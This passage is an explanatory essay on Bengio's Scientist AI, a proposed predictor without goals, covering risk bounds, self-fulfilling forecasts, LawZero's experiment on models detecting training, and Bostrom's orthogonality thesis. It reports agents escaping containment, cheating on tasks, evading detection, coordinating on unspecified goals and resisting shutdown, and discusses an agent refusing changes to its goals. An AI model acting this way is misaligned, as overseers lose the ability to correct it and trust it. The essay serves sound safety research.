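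*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.6 implies a 1 percent chance that the patch will wipe the customers' data, and another with a weight of 0.4 implies a 50 percent chance. The Scientist AI would calculate the risk as 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206, or about 21 percent. Using only the more likely theory would give an estimate of 1 percent. A separate program can then block the patch if the Scientist AI's estimated risk is above a limit that people have set.

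A question like this has only one correct answer, given the data and the prior. A perfect Scientist AI would therefore have no more choice about answering "21 percent" than a person has about whether 391 is prime. It would be a Weather Watcher that can answer questions. It might still have to select which searches and calculations to run, but its makers would judge those selections only by whether they made the answer more accurate.

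Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how they hope to stop their system, the Scientist AI, from acquiring goals during training. Ordinary language models learn to continue what people write, which reflects what people want. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records such as "a banker wrote that the bank is safe", and would have to estimate separately whether the bank *is* safe. Training would also never reward it for what happens after people use its answers.

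They also prove a limit on the risk that training will produce a dangerous predictor anyway:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To find *R*, we would sort randomly generated predictors into groups of similar accuracy and take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a group. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

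The proof is short, and the main question is whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, but it is probably misleading, because a predictor that doesn't recognise flattery as harmful is likely to miss it in every conversation. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice.

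### Could a predictor end up choosing?

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the Scientist AI announces a 90 percent chance that a bank will fail. Customers withdraw their savings, and the bank probably does fail. If it instead announces a 5 percent chance, customers keep their savings there and the bank probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. Here even a pure predictor seems to have a choice, and a hidden preference about the bank could decide which forecast it publishes.

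In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested having the predictor estimate what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In the 2026 version, the predictor predicts what would follow from publishing each forecast, and a separate program selects one using rules that people have written and can inspect. The predictor no longer chooses the forecast, but the system as a whole still selects one.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. It also finds a philosophical difficulty in an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 version of the Scientist AI design seems to avoid this difficulty, since it lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers. If it worked, it would be a reasoner that could represent itself but had no motives, so the argument that a thinker can question its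 own motives, and must therefore choose between them, would not apply to it.

A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out that action, and telling it what happened. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say that preventing it will take laws as well as technical safeguards. A good predictor therefore has most of what an agent needs, but the fact that someone can use it this way doesn't make the predictor itself an agent.

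### What exists so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build this kind of system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero doesn't have a finished Scientist AI yet. The 2026 paper describes what the relabelling of the training data must achieve but gives no completed method, and it leaves tests of several important assumptions for later. As of 2025, researchers had used the proposed methods for generating theories only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write.

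In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers masked some of an ordinary language model's activations, or added random noise to them, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked it to identify that sentence. All the models they tested did so easily, often with perfect scores. LawZero is interested in this because developers use similar masking and noise in training, so a model might learn to detect when it is being trained. The experiment doesn't show whether a predictor without goals is possible.

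LawZero is also researching agents built around its predictor, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). That fits Gwern's prediction about what people will want, though in LawZero's design the predictor itself would still have no goals.

### Goals that come from training

A closer approximation to a reasoner without goals may already exist. Before a company trains a language model to follow instructions, the model only predicts how a text will continue, and Bengio and colleagues don't count it as goal-directed at that stage. It can often continue an argument correctly, so it seems to do some reasoning. But many of the texts it continues were written by people trying to achieve something. When it continues a swindler's letter, it produces what a swindler would write, and it isn't obvious how this differs from having the swindler's aim while writing the letter.

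After further training, it is harder to deny that models have goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI cites experiments in which some leading models resisted being shut down before they had finished their tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

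Together with emergent misalignment, this is good evidence that current training can produce goals nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence that *reasoning* produces them, because developers also rewarded these models for completing tasks. To tell these explanations apart, we would want to compare models that reason equally well but differ in whether they were rewarded for what their outputs achieved. A working Scientist AI would make that comparison possible.

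Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes, then trying to find a set of scores, or utilities, that would account for the choices. This works only if the choices are fairly consistent. If a model prefers £50 to a kettle, the kettle to a book token, and the book token to £50, no set of scores will fit. They found that larger models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that models have value systems of their own, which do more than repeat biases from the training data.

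Other researchers have questioned whether these preferences are stable. A model may rank the kettle above the book token only because it has to name one, and may reverse the ranking when somebody rewords the question. The reasoning models that Kortukov and colleagues tested didn't always respond to a prompt in the same way, but those tests weren't about preferences between outcomes.

Larger models could give stable and coherent answers just because they contain more information about people, including what a consistent person would say. Someone who knows *Pride and Prejudice* well could answer questions consistently as Elizabeth Bennet without sharing her preferences. How agents act when they think nobody is watching is probably better evidence of their goals.

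### Any intelligence, any goal

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that better reasoners need not have better goals, although we might expect them to if reasoning brought goals with it. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

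Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who doesn't care about future pain if it will come on a Tuesday, and so would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute this, but says that such a man could still be extremely good at planning.

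The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom points out that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do move whoever has them, a very intelligent being might still never acquire those beliefs, or might have a desire strong enough to override them. He qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and that an intelligent being that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a machine the goal they wanted. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

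Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence doesn't determine which goal a being has. Even if that is true, an intelligent being might still need to have some goal, just as a book on any subject can have more or less any number of pages but not zero. The thesis is therefore compatible with the Scientist AI but doesn't show that such an AI is possible.

Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to keep their final goals as they are, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that intelligence will lead an agent to reflective choice. If we offered the sand-counter a chance to lose interest in sand, it would refuse, because it would realize that it would then count fewer grains. It might understand its own motives perfectly and still never revise its final goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. That agent would change what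 it cares about, but only because it already wanted to be compassionate.
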